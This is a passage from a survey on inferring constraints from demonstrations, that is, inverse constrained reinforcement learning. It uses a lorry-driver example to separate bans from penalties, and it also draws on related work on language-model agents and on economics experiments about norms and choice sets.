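Both numbers depend on which risks the demonstrators happened to face. Suppose lorries must not be on the pass after dark, and a driver accepts up to a 5% chance of breaking this rule. Her depot offers three departure times, with chances of 1%, 3% and 30%. She uses the first two, so the estimate is 3%. A colleague with the same tolerance works at a depot that offers only 1% and 30%, so the estimate for him is 1%. At a third depot, even the earliest departure carries an 8% chance. The estimate there is at least 8%, although the drivers might accept far less if they had a choice.

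For the first two drivers, the estimate is only a lower limit, and their logs are consistent with any tolerance from that limit up to nearly 30%. For drivers at the third depot, the estimate may provide no information about their tolerance.

McPherson and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 simulated journeys across a grid with eight directions of movement. Each move had a 10% chance of slipping in one of the other seven directions, and the demonstrators tolerated a 25% chance of entering a forbidden square. The first three constraints the algorithm picked raised the likelihood sharply, and the gains fell off after the fourth. The fifth was a true constraint, but the sixth was wrong. The remaining true constraints were outside the area the demonstrators had covered, and the algorithm instead picked a square on the edge of that area. This is expected from the method, because forbidding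 distant squares that few predicted journeys reach hardly changes the likelihood.

The test doesn't show that the method can measure tolerance, because the researchers gave every candidate constraint the correct threshold of 25%. The method could not have inferred the threshold from this grid anyway. Away from the walls, a move towards a neighbouring square has a 90% chance of entering it, and any other move has a chance of 10%/7, or about 1.4%. Every threshold from 1.4% to just under 90% therefore forbids the same moves, and the lowest-threshold rule would have returned 1.4% for demonstrators who tolerated 25%.

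A tolerated probability also differs from risk aversion, because the threshold applies however much time the driver could save, whereas a risk-averse driver weighs the risk against the saving. The cautious driver counts the 2% chance of getting stuck as a loss of 40 minutes. A learner that knows the odds but assumes she decides by averages values the shortcut at +10 minutes, so each trip on which she avoids it favours a constraint by a factor of about 8. The learner infers that she has zero tolerance for getting stuck, yet she would take the same risk to save 45 minutes. McPherson and colleagues suggest that models of risk-sensitive choice might describe human experts better, and leave this for future work.

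### Soft and Bayesian versions

Gaurav and colleagues infer soft constraints, which only have to hold on average. Their algorithm alternates between finding the best behaviour under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint so that this behaviour breaks it but the expert's does not. They prove that an idealised version ends up reproducing the expert's behaviour, but the proof does not cover the practical version. Even for the idealised version, it does not guarantee that the inferred constraint is the right one, because it only concerns behaviour.

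*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) represents constraints as penalties. The method estimates a reward function from the demonstrations and subtracts it from the known reward to get the penalty. A toll that the observer doesn't know about is therefore correctly represented as a finite loss. The paper also offers a way to convert penalties into probabilities that something is constrained. The probability rises with the size of the penalty relative to the spread of the learned rewards, so a toll that feels as bad as a 60-minute delay would be classed as a probable ban.

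Bayesian methods return a probability for each possible constraint instead of a single best answer. In the lorry example, this helps only if the possibilities include a toll. The log is just 1.03 times as likely under the ban as under a 60-minute toll, so the learner would end with almost the same probabilities it started with. These avoid unwarranted certainty, but they come from the prior rather than the log.

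Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, give each feature a yes-or-no indicator and a penalty. Only the product of the two enters the reward, so a "yes" means that the feature carries some penalty, however small. The indicator therefore doesn't separate forbidden features from those that are merely discouraged. In one of their tests, the true penalties for entering two regions were 10 and 100, and both regions counted as constraints.

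Their data are richer than the driver's log because users sort demonstrations into good, bad and very bad groups and can say how far apart the groups are. The learner therefore has data on what happens when somebody enters the region and on how a person judged it.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets the designer choose a confidence level and returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. The constraint can loosen as demonstrations accumulate. This protects against too few demonstrations but not against a wrong reward function. If the learner doesn't know about the toll, another 100 trips on the main road only make a ban look more likely.

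### Imperfect and varied demonstrators

Work from 2025 and 2026 relaxes several older assumptions, but usually still assumes that the reward is known. Earlier methods needed either risky exploration or recordings that might contain violations, whereas *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations. The method first learns the dynamics from these demonstrations, then generates variations on the demonstrated paths that would have earned more reward and uses them as synthetic examples of forbidden behaviour. It also uses the fact that, at the best permitted point, a constraint must block any direction in which the reward still rises.

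In simulated robot tasks, this method recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from fixed data. But its main setting assumes that the reward is known and that experts obey the rules and take paths that small changes can't improve. In the lorry case, the method would generate a trip over the shortcut, credit it with saving 20 minutes and use it as an example of a violation. Training without risky exploration is safer, but it removes a chance to discover that the road is open.

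Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, also assume that the learner can observe the rewards. Their algorithm scores each action by its expected reward and its apparent safety, so the learner may follow a promising path even if some steps might be unsafe. This avoids the most extreme caution, but the learner sometimes breaks a real constraint.

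Other work deals with demonstrators who differ from each other. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) say in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* that most methods assume a single expert or several with identical objectives. Their method separates constraints that everybody shares from preferences that vary between people. It might identify dislike of the toll as a preference if only some drivers mind it, but if all of them do, they will all avoid the shortcut, just as they would if it were banned. Liu and colleagues describe a method that sorts demonstrators into groups and infers a separate constraint for each, so a group of cautious drivers could look like a group with a stricter rule.

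Separating preferences from rules is even harder when the data don't distinguish them. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) criticises existing methods for requiring the designer to separate task goals from safety goals beforehand, and considers the more realistic case in which people's judgements reflect an unknown mixture of both.

Demonstrators also break rules. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) defines a norm as a rule that everyone follows at least a certain proportion of the time. Its algorithm infers both prohibitions and obligations from compliance and violations. If the required proportion were 98%, crossing an area on one trip in 100 would no longer rule out a ban on crossing it.

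Methods for learning from poor demonstrators make nearly the opposite assumption from constraint inference. According to Li and colleagues, they typically treat the expert as unconstrained but imperfect, and assume that near-optimal behaviour already exists somewhere in the data. They try to find it by ranking the demonstrations or removing the noise. Such a method would select the driver's best trips on the main road, whereas constraint inference would lead to the conclusion that the shortcut is closed. Neither approach accounts for the possibility that she avoids the shortcut because she handles hairpins badly.

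Depending on the model, the same avoidance can also count as evidence of danger. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) learns from videos of people and treats the regions they avoid, and the detours they make, as signs of risk. A constraint inference algorithm could label the same regions as forbidden, because the label depends on what the designer decides avoidance means.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses start and goal points so that the resulting demonstrations reduce uncertainty about the constraint. If a driver avoids part of a mountain road, these demonstrations can show more precisely which part. But if a toll applies to exactly that part, locating it more precisely does not show whether the driver avoids it because of the toll or because it is closed.

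### Demonstrations for language-model agents

Researchers have begun to apply constraint inference to language models, whose actions are words or commands. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats the choice of each word as a step in a Markov decision process. It builds on a result that demonstrations alone, without knowledge of the reward, are enough for a learner to form a conservative estimate of what is safe. As Liu and colleagues explain, such estimates treat anything that a mixture of the demonstrated behaviours could produce as safe and everything else as unsafe. A wrong reward function can't mislead this method, but the method forbids the shortcut no matter why the driver avoided it.

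*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) uses both positive and negative demonstrations. In the proof of concept, a 5 × 5 grid with one dangerous room is described in text, and the agent reads which room it is in and chooses a direction. Positive demonstrations reach the goal safely, while negative ones enter the dangerous room. During training, the researchers add a second dangerous room to see whether the agent adapts.

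The simplest version of the agent learns a table of the estimated danger of each move from each room. Before the change, it averaged 0.83 violations per run, compared with 1.76 for an agent without a constraint. After the change, the averages were 1.52 and 2.59. The agent reached the goal safely in only about a fifth of runs in both cases, and results varied widely between trials.

A version based on DistilBERT, a small language model, made no violations. But it too succeeded in only 20% of runs, compared with 90% for the same model with a hand-written constraint, so it may have avoided violations partly because it didn't get far. The agents learned how dangerous particular moves were, so the experiment did not test rules expressed in words, despite the paper's title.

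Negative demonstrations make inference much easier, because the learner no longer has to work out why an action is missing from the data. However, someone who already knows the rule has to produce or label them. The labels can also be too broad. Chua and colleagues train the constraint to mark every move in a negative demonstration as a violation, including the harmless moves on the way to the dangerous room. This may be one reason some safe moves were rated slightly more dangerous than they should have been.

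An agent can also discover hidden rules by trial and error. *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) pairs an acting model with a second model that infers, from the history of attempts, which unstated rules explain the failures. This improved average performance on five text-based tasks by 14 to 19 points. A failed command in a text game does little harm and gives the agent direct evidence about the rule. A driverless lorry could test the mountain road only by driving on it, which would break any ban. Even if nobody stopped the lorry, the crossing would not prove that the road was open.

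## Forbidden or merely costly

A large enough benefit outweighs a penalty but not a constraint, so the lorry driver's response to a larger benefit should show which of the two keeps her off the mountain road. Her ordinary log doesn't include that test. The road would save her the same 20 minutes every day, so a suitable penalty can explain her behaviour as well as a constraint can.

### Why a penalty can stand in for a constraint

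The reason is a standard tool of optimisation, the Lagrange multiplier. Write J(π, r) for the total reward a person expects from following policy π, and J(π, c) for how much she expects to do of something restricted, such as crossing the pass. A person under a constraint solves this problem:

maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ δ.

For an absolute ban, the limit δ is zero. Lagrange's method removes the limit and charges a price λ for each unit of the restricted activity:

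maximise J(π, r) − λ(J(π, c) − δ).

The term λδ is the same whatever she does, so she is in effect maximising the reward r − λc. If λ is just high enough to keep her within the limit, she behaves as she would under the constraint. Economists call this λ the shadow price of the limit.

Suppose the shortcut saves 20 minutes, nobody gets stuck, and σ is 5 minutes. Without a limit, the driver would take it on 98% of trips, but her firm allows it on only 5% of trips on average. The shadow price λ solves exp((20 − λ)/5) = 0.05/0.95, which gives about 34.7 minutes. A second driver has no such limit but pays a toll that feels as bad as losing 34.7 minutes. She also takes the shortcut on 5% of trips, so we could not tell the two drivers apart with any amount of data from this one task.

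Under softmax choice, a toll can only approximate the behavior seen under an absolute ban, but a toll that feels like 60 minutes already comes close. A driver who always picks the best option never crosses if the toll feels like more than 20 minutes.

### Folding the constraint into the reward

Many constraint inference methods nest three searches, one for the constraint, one for its weight λ, and one for the best behaviour given both. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) proves that the search for λ is unnecessary if the set of candidate cost functions includes every non-negative multiple of each of its members. The learner can then search directly for a cost function that already includes the right weight, which is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a known reward and an unknown penalty.

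The condition affects the design of the method because some earlier methods represent a constraint with a classifier. The classifier's output lies between zero and one, so it cannot reach 34.7.

They tested the idea on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of their track. An improved version of the simpler method earned significantly more reward before the first violation than an established three-level method on all four summary statistics. It also broke the constraint significantly less often on three of the four. Results varied a lot between runs. The two methods also used different training algorithms, so the gain may not come entirely from dropping λ.

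This is a good engineering case for the simpler method, which has fewer settings to tune and can draw on the much larger literature on reward inference. But the benchmark tests each robot in the task it learned from, where a penalty and a constraint should work equally well. Hugessen and colleagues point out that the learned function needs a new multiplier when it serves as a constraint in a new task.

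Suppose roadworks slow down the main road in the lorry example, so that the shortcut now saves 40 minutes. The driver under the firm's limit still crosses on 5% of trips, and her shadow price rises to 54.7 minutes. The toll still feels like 34.7 minutes to the other driver, who now crosses on 74% of trips. A learner that kept the old penalty would be right about the second driver but would greatly overestimate how often the first one crosses. If it rescaled the penalty to 54.7 minutes, it would be right about the first driver and greatly underestimate the second. The original log contains no evidence for choosing one penalty over the other.

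In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) prefer hard constraints to penalties in safety-critical settings because they consider an explicit unsafe region more useful there. For example, an autonomous car must avoid the scene of an accident whatever its task. This is a sensible rule for the car, but it isn't evidence of why a human driver avoided the scene.

### Many tasks with one shared constraint

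If the trouble comes from having one task, the natural remedy is to collect several. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, start from the observation that some rules hold whatever a person is doing. A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Their method assumes that the reward for each task is known and that the tasks share the same dynamics and the same constraint. It then works as follows:

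1. Guess a constraint that every expert satisfies in every task.
2. For each task, find the behaviour that earns the most reward under that constraint.
3. Choose a new constraint that penalises these behaviours as much as possible relative to the experts', counting all tasks together.
4. Repeat, and keep the constraint that does best on data held back for testing.

In the third step, a learner with only one task tends to forbid everything the expert did not do. With more tasks, the experts visit more places, and the learner can no longer forbid any place they visit.

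Kim and his co-authors tested constraint learning on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, using ten tasks with different combinations of start and goal. The robot could physically pass through the walls, but doing so counted as a violation. A constraint learned from a single task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them did not work either. Training one constraint on all ten tasks roughly recovered the maze.

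When tasks vary, a limit on an average may no longer be equivalent to a single fixed penalty. The firm's 5% rule has a shadow price of 34.7 minutes when the shortcut saves 20 minutes and 54.7 when it saves 40, so no single penalty reproduces the rule's effect in both cases. For this reason, Kim and colleagues give each task its own multiplier, and they note that running inverse reinforcement learning on the pooled data would not be enough.

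An absolute ban is harder to distinguish from a toll. If the shortcut over the pass saves between 5 and 20 minutes on each of ten delivery routes, a toll that feels like 60 minutes to the driver will prevent its use on nearly every trip, just as a ban would. The two can be told apart only if the shortcut saves close to 60 minutes or more on at least one route. In the maze, the goals moved but reaching one was never worth much more than reaching another, so the ten tasks could show where the walls were but not how large a reward would get an expert to cross one.

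Kim and his co-authors also state when demonstrations would determine a constraint completely, apart from its scale. The learner needs as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of situation and action, which is 648 for a grid of 81 squares with eight moves from each. Each expert must be at the constraint's limit, and none may be a mixture of the others. Every policy must also take every action with some positive frequency, so the condition can cover a limit on an average but not an action that never occurs.

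They consider complete recovery too ambitious anyway. They instead guarantee that, given enough example tasks, the learner will do well on average in new tasks of the same kind. That may be enough for a haulier whose future deliveries resemble past ones, but it offers little for the one day when crossing the pass would save six hours.

However much the tasks vary, they may share a driver, which creates another problem. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that these methods tend to recover all the situations from which breaking the rule has become inevitable, rather than the forbidden situations themselves. Suppose no lorry may be on a mountain pass after 5 pm, and the crossing takes this driver two hours. She never sets off after 3 pm, so the learner treats starting the crossing after 3 pm as forbidden, even though a faster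 lorry that needs 90 minutes could legally leave at 3.30. The inferred constraint combines the rule with her lorry's speed, and separating them requires recording vehicles or drivers with different dynamics.

### Raising the benefit until the driver gives in

Economists would use a more direct method and pay the driver to take the shortcut. A haulier can offer her a bonus for each crossing, equal in value to a known number of minutes of her time, and see whether she accepts.

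How much this reveals depends on the size of the bonus. With σ at 5 minutes, a driver for whom the shortcut is a net loss of 5 minutes takes it on 27% of trips, so the probability of 20 trips without it is 0.002. If the net loss is 30 minutes, that probability is 0.95. The table gives the probability of 20 trips without the shortcut for several costs, where the benefit is the time saved plus the bonus.

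| Cost of crossing to the driver, in minutes | Benefit of 20 | Benefit of 45 | Benefit of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| 100 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.002 |
| 200 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| Ban she always obeys | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the learner is deciding between a ban and a cost of 50 minutes. Twenty empty trips favour the ban by a factor of 1.05 at the usual benefit of 20, and by a factor of more than 500 at a benefit of 45. Neither result is evidence against a cost of 200. The haulier therefore has to estimate the largest plausible cost from other evidence, such as the posted toll or what drivers pay to save time elsewhere, and offer more than that, because a long series of small bonuses cannot replace one large bonus.

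If the driver eventually takes the turning, the learner knows that her reason for avoiding it could be outweighed, but that reason may have been caution, low skill or misjudgement rather than a toll. If she never takes it, she may be obeying a ban or may not have noticed the turning.

The learner needs data on each driver's responses. If a bonus brings the shortcut's share of all trips to 40%, every driver may be using it on 40% of trips, or 40% of drivers may be using it every time while the rest would refuse it whatever the bonus. Only in the second case might some drivers be obeying a rule. Drawing the bonus at random each day also helps, because a driver who sees it rise week after week may refuse the shortcut while waiting for a larger bonus.

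### When money changes the rule

All this assumes that a payment changes only the benefit. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, report a field experiment in which that assumption failed. They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late, forcing a teacher to stay. For four weeks they only counted late arrivals. Then, for twelve weeks, six of the centres fined parents 10 shekels per child for arriving more than 10 minutes late.

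Lateness rose to nearly twice its earlier level in the centres with the fine, and it did not fall again when they abolished the fine. The added cost alone should have reduced lateness. In "A Fine Is a Price", Gneezy and Rustichini argue that parents had felt obliged to be punctual, and that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something they could buy. Parents may also have inferred from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them. The experiment tested only a small fine, so a much larger one might still have reduced lateness.

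A bonus for using the pass could have a similar effect. The driver may conclude that an employer who pays for crossings can't consider them forbidden. She would then be accepting because the bonus removed the rule, not because it made up for a toll. To check for this, the haulier would have to offer the bonus at only some depots, then withdraw it. A driver whose only reason was a toll should return to the main road when the bonus ends. If she keeps using the pass, the offer probably changed what she thinks is allowed, or taught her something about the road.

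### Choices that may not take effect

Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, look for a sense of duty by changing the probability that a decision has any consequences, rather than by raising anyone's pay. In their laboratory experiment, 71 people decided how much of a sum of money to give to charity and sealed the decision in an envelope. A public random draw, whose odds the participants knew beforehand, then determined whether the experimenters opened the envelope and carried out the decision or shredded it unread.

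Somebody who cares only about outcomes should ignore the odds that the envelope will be opened. The decision changes nothing if the envelope is shredded, so they should choose as if it were certain to be opened. This holds for cautious people too, since the argument requires only that they prefer lotteries that make better outcomes more likely. Somebody who always puts duty first should also ignore the odds, because the duty is the same either way. Only a person who weighs duty against consequences should respond to the odds. As the chance of opening falls, she gives up less on average by being generous, while the satisfaction of having decided rightly stays the same.

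Participants gave an average of 25% of the money when their decision had a 15 in 16 chance of counting, and 38% when it had a 3 in 16 chance. The sample was small, so the evidence is modest, and the main regression was significant only at the 10% level. In an online version with 902 people, giving rose from 18% when the decision was certain to count to 27% when it had a 1 in 100 chance of counting. However, the experimenters could see every online decision, so some participants may have wanted to make a good impression.

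Chen and Schonger also tested other explanations. Some participants might have been aiming for a particular expected income for the charity, so in one condition the charity received the whole sum whenever the decision did not count. Participants with that aim should have given less when their decision was less likely to count, but people still gave more. They also did not decide faster in those cases, as they might have if they had stopped thinking carefully.

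A haulier could copy the design by asking a driver to choose a route the evening before. With probability p her choice stands, and otherwise she is assigned the main road. Suppose one driver dislikes paying a toll on the shortcut as much as losing 25 minutes, and another dislikes choosing a forbidden road just as much. When p is 1, both value choosing the shortcut at 20 − 25 = −5 and choose it on 27% of days. When p is 0.1, the second driver values it at 0.1 × 20 − 25 = −23, because the expected saving has shrunk but her discomfort has not, and she chooses it on about 1% of days.

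For the first driver, both the toll and the saving shrink, for a net of −0.5. Her behavior then depends on what σ represents. If it represents imprecision, she takes the shortcut on 48% of days, because her choice now matters so little. If it represents advantages of the trip that only she can see, these shrink too, and she stays at 27%. Either way, the toll does not produce the sharp drop that the sense of duty does.

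However, the test does not distinguish a driver who would never choose a forbidden road from one who always picks the best outcome and finds the toll too high, because both give the same answer at every p. To tell them apart, the haulier would have to combine the random draw with a bonus large enough to tempt the second driver. The set-up is easier with a remotely operated robot, because software can carry out the operator's command with a known probability and otherwise follow a default.

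Chen and Schonger model pure duty as a preference that comes before all others, not as a smaller choice set. They use choice sets only for external limits, which an observer can see. The two models predict the same choices for the lorry driver as long as some permitted road is open. When every option breaks some rule, a person with ranked duties picks the least serious violation, but deleting forbidden actions leaves her with nothing to choose.

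### Paying to follow a pointless rule

Other experiments measure how far people will follow a pointless rule. In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) told participants to follow a rule that benefited nobody and cost them money for as long as they obeyed it. They model the results with a utility function that subtracts a loss for departing from a norm, multiplied by a personal sensitivity φ. In the terms used here, the model treats a norm as a cost, which is larger for people with a higher φ.

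Sensitivity to rules appeared to carry over between settings. In a game where players contribute to a common fund, cooperation lasted when the researchers grouped the strongest rule-followers together, but it soon collapsed in groups of rule-breakers.

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) ran simplified versions of the task with 14,034 people, mostly online. Each participant moved a circle across a screen, past a traffic light, to a finishing line. The payment started at 20 units and fell by one each second. According to the instructions, the rule was to wait until the light turned green, which took 12 seconds. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt nobody.

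Even so, 70% of participants waited. The share was 58% among those who first had to answer questions about how the payments worked. This suggests that some of the others had not realised how much waiting cost them, so some of the apparent respect for the rule may have been misjudgement. Collectors can reduce this problem by checking that demonstrators understand the payoffs before recording starts.

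The researchers also asked people what they would do if various shares of other participants broke the rule. About 20% said they would follow it regardless, 34% would never follow it, and 31% would follow it once enough others did. Rule-following fell from 77% to 55% when participants could watch recordings of six other people, all of whom had jumped the light. For many people, then, the decision to follow a rule depends partly on what others do, and a log recorded while every colleague respects the closure may not show how the driver would behave if those colleagues began to ignore it.

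In another experiment, breaking the rule cancelled a one-dollar donation to charity in some versions, and in some of those the software could also take away all of the violator's earnings. Conformity was 55% with neither consequence and 61% with only the donation at stake. Adding a 10% chance of punishment barely changed conformity (62%), but a 90% chance raised it to 78%. Breaking the rule still increases expected earnings at 10% but not at 90%, so at least some participants were weighing the punishment.

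These experiments all offered participants little money and used waits of about the same length. They show that most people give up roughly half of a small payment to obey an arbitrary instruction, but people might do this whether they treat the rule as absolute or only moderately dislike breaking it. To tell these apart, a collector would have to vary the length of the red light or the amount lost per second for each person separately. Even then, the results would describe a driver's general attitude to rules. They could make a ban more or less believable as an explanation for her empty log, but they could not show that the mountain road is closed.

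### Asking what others find acceptable

Asking people whether a rule exists may be easier than inferring it from what they do. In a method Krupka and Weber published in 2013, respondents rate how socially appropriate an action is and earn money if their rating matches the one most others give. Their best strategy is therefore to report what everybody is likely to recognise as the norm, rather than their personal taste.

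Gächter and colleagues used this method on their traffic light. Nearly 80% of respondents rated waiting as very appropriate, and 90% rated jumping the light as somewhat or very inappropriate, but 42% of the participants who had answered the questions about payment jumped it. People can agree that a norm exists without following it. Similarly, a driver who stays on the main road may agree that the pass is off limits but avoid it for another reason.

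Ratings are easy to collect because nobody has to drive anywhere. Drivers at the same depot could rate how acceptable it is to use the shortcut on an ordinary day, with a toll, with a bonus, or with an urgent delivery. If the only obstacle is a toll, most should rate using it as perfectly acceptable. The ratings can then help the collector decide which situations are worth arranging on the road.

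Kimbrough and Vostroknutov write that economists wanted such a method because a fixed taste for fairness could not easily explain some experimental results. In experiments by List, people who could share money with a stranger became much less generous when they could also take money from the stranger, even though they could still give. Krupka and Weber found that ratings of how appropriate an action was shifted with the available options and helped account for the drop in generosity.

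### The person who never takes the largest slice

The economist Amartya Sen described a simpler case of a choice that depends on the menu. A guest wants as much cake as possible, but it would be rude to take the largest slice. He takes the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one. If somebody else has already taken the large slice, the medium one is the largest left, so he takes the small one.

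No fixed scores for the three slices can produce both choices. The first choice requires the medium slice to score higher than the small one, and the second requires the opposite. Deleting the large slice from his choice set doesn't explain them either, because he would then choose the medium slice both times. The rule applies to whichever slice is largest.

Suppose the drivers at a depot choose from a board of routes and by custom leave the shortest for whoever has had the longest week. A driver who hasn't had the longest week takes the 80-minute route when the board lists routes of 60, 80 and 100 minutes, but takes the 100-minute route when the 60-minute one is missing. Under a softmax choice model with fixed route values and a σ of 5 minutes, the odds of her choosing the 80-minute route over the 100-minute route are about 55 to one, whatever else is on the board. A learner that had seen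 only full boards would infer that something was wrong with the 60-minute route, and would wrongly predict that she takes the 80-minute route when the 60-minute one is missing.

This suggests a test that requires no payment. The collector adds or removes options that the demonstrator never takes and watches whether her choices among the others change. They should not change if she avoids a road only because of a toll, a closure or a fear of its hairpins. If they do change, a norm that depends on the whole set of options is a good candidate, although a new option can also carry information. For example, a new bypass signposted for lorries might make her wonder whether the old pass is safe. If her choices stay the same, an ordinary ban is still possible.

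A designer could fix the reward function by adding a penalty for taking the shortest route available. That is legitimate, but it raises this section's opening question again, since the penalty might be finite or absolute. The designer also has to think of the feature first, and would find no sign of it in a log where the demonstrator had the same options every time.

### If everyone has a price

One objection is that people break real rules when enough is at stake. The driver who ignores every bonus would surely cross the closed pass to get an injured colleague to hospital, and perhaps for a year's salary as well. If a constraint has to exclude an action whatever its payoff, human behaviour may contain no constraints, only disincentives of different strengths.

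The objection may be close to the truth about behaviour. Some of the traffic light results support it, and Chen and Schonger found that people, on average, trade duty against money. But the objection conflates the rule with the person's obedience to it. The authorities closed the pass to everybody, and the closure still applies when the stakes are high enough for one driver to ignore it. A learner designed to predict her behaviour may do best with a large finite penalty. But a driverless lorry that used the same penalty would cross the closed road whenever its cargo was urgent enough, which the closure does not permit.

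Hoeft and colleagues (2025) contrast two views of how law affects a decision. Economists usually treat it as one more cost to weigh. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that a person who accepts the law's authority stops weighing the advantages of the forbidden action. On his view, a driver may ignore bonuses of any ordinary size and still break the rule in an emergency, because the rule was never meant to exclude that kind of reason. Her choice would then depend on the type of benefit as well as its size, so someone collecting demonstrations would have to vary both.

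Societies may also have reasons to state rules more rigidly than people apply them. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) propose that categorical rules help when it is unclear why somebody failed to cooperate. Officials at the foot of the pass cannot check every driver's excuse, so it may be simpler to accept none, even if judging each case on its merits would sometimes give a better result.

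A single crossing of the closed pass is therefore ambiguous. An algorithm that accepts only constraints satisfied by every demonstration would treat the road as open. One that estimates penalties would assign a finite penalty to crossing. If the collector also recorded the trip's purpose and whether the authorities excused it, the learner could infer a ban with an exception for emergencies.

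## Options the demonstrator never considered

A driver who never takes a shortcut, whatever bonus she is offered for it, may be obeying a ban, or she may never have noticed the turning. In both cases the shortcut is missing from her choice set, the options she chooses among. At a depot with many drivers, some may have the shortcut in their choice sets and others may not, and the learner sees only which roads they take. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, because researchers who study purchases rarely know which products a customer compared.

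### One formula for every missing option

Let π(C) be the frequency with which demonstrators choose from a particular choice set C. The probability of an action a is then

P(a) = Σ π(C) P(a | C), summed over the choice sets C that contain a.

*What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) traces this model to a 1977 paper by the economist Charles Manski. Within each choice set C, P(a | C) can be the usual softmax. Constraint inference is the special case in which everyone chooses from the same set.

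Suppose there are only two roads, and the main road is always in the set. If φ is the share of trips on which the shortcut is in it too, the formula becomes

P(shortcut) = φ × P(shortcut | both roads in the choice set).

φ is 30% if the authorities bar 70% of the depot's lorries from the pass. It is also 30% if a landslide blocks the pass on 70% of days, or if 70% of the drivers have never noticed the turning. A ban, an unavailable option and an unnoticed option all enter the formula as a choice set without the shortcut, so the formula cannot distinguish between them.

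Even φ is hard to infer, because we only observe the product of φ and the chance that a driver who considers the shortcut takes it. Suppose drivers use the shortcut on 15% of trips and σ is 5 minutes. If everyone compares both roads, the shortcut must be about 9 minutes worse than the main road. If only 30% compare them, those drivers take the shortcut half the time, so the two roads must be equally good.

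Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, distinguish choice sets that somebody could have recorded from those that exist only in a person's mind. A researcher may not know which colleges admitted a student, for example, but the colleges have records. No such record shows which computers a buyer was aware of. Records could likewise show that a road was closed, but not that a driver overlooked a turning. Both undermine the usual inference from choices to preferences, because a driver whose only option is the main road will take it whatever she prefers.

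### Use that levels off

φ can't be seen in an ordinary log, but it can become visible when the shortcut gets more attractive. Suppose the shortcut saves 20 minutes, nobody gets stuck on it, and σ is 5 minutes. At the northern depot, 30% of drivers have the shortcut in their choice set, and they mind its toll as much as losing 25 minutes. At the southern depot, all drivers have it in their choice set, but they mind crossing as much as losing 32 minutes. Drivers at both depots use it on 8% of trips.

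Now the toll falls to zero, and then the haulier pays a growing bonus. The table shows the share of trips that use the shortcut.

| Toll reduction plus bonus, in minutes | Northern depot (30% have the option) | Southern depot (all have it, at a higher cost) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% |
| 10 | 22% | 40% |
| 20 | 29% | 83% |
| 30 | 30% | 97% |
| 40 | 30% | over 99% |

Use levels off at 30% in the north and approaches 100% in the south. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2021), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, give the formal basis for this test. With two options, one of which is always in the choice set, the probability of choosing the other at price x is

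P(option | x) = φ × F(c(x)).

The cutoff c(x) separates people who prefer the option at that price from those who don't, and F(c(x)) is the share who prefer it. Once the price is good enough that everyone who compares the two prefers the option, F equals one and the observed share equals φ. If the price never gets that good, φ could lie anywhere between the highest observed share and 100%.

A group of drivers who strongly dread the hairpins can produce the same plateau. Suppose all drivers at a western depot compare both roads, but 70% dread the hairpins as much as losing 200 minutes, and the rest are like the 30% in the north. The depot's figures would match the northern column in every row, because a benefit of 60 minutes is far too small to persuade the 70%. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle exclude such cases by assuming that there is somebody at every level of willingness between the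 least and most willing person. This assumption is hard to defend at a depot that may employ both trained and untrained drivers. As when testing a single driver, the haulier has to offer a benefit that would outweigh even the strongest plausible dread of the hairpins.

Offering a bonus for the mountain road also tells drivers that the road exists, so use at the northern depot could rise past 30%. The haulier can show every driver the road on a map before the test. If use still stops at 30%, ignorance of the road does not explain the other 70%, although a ban or a very high cost still might.

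### Estimating choice sets together with risk aversion

Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle applied these ideas to insurance. A deductible is the part of a claim that the customer pays. A customer with a low deductible pays a higher premium but loses less after an accident. The researchers need an ordering condition on preferences and suitable variation in prices to estimate how cautious customers are and which deductibles they consider.

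The ordering condition, known as single crossing, requires that if a person prefers the safer of any two policies, everyone more risk-averse prefers it too. Each pair of policies then has one cutoff level of risk aversion at which people switch, and the researcher can calculate it from the prices and the probability of a claim. The two roads would satisfy the condition if drivers differed only in how cautious they are.

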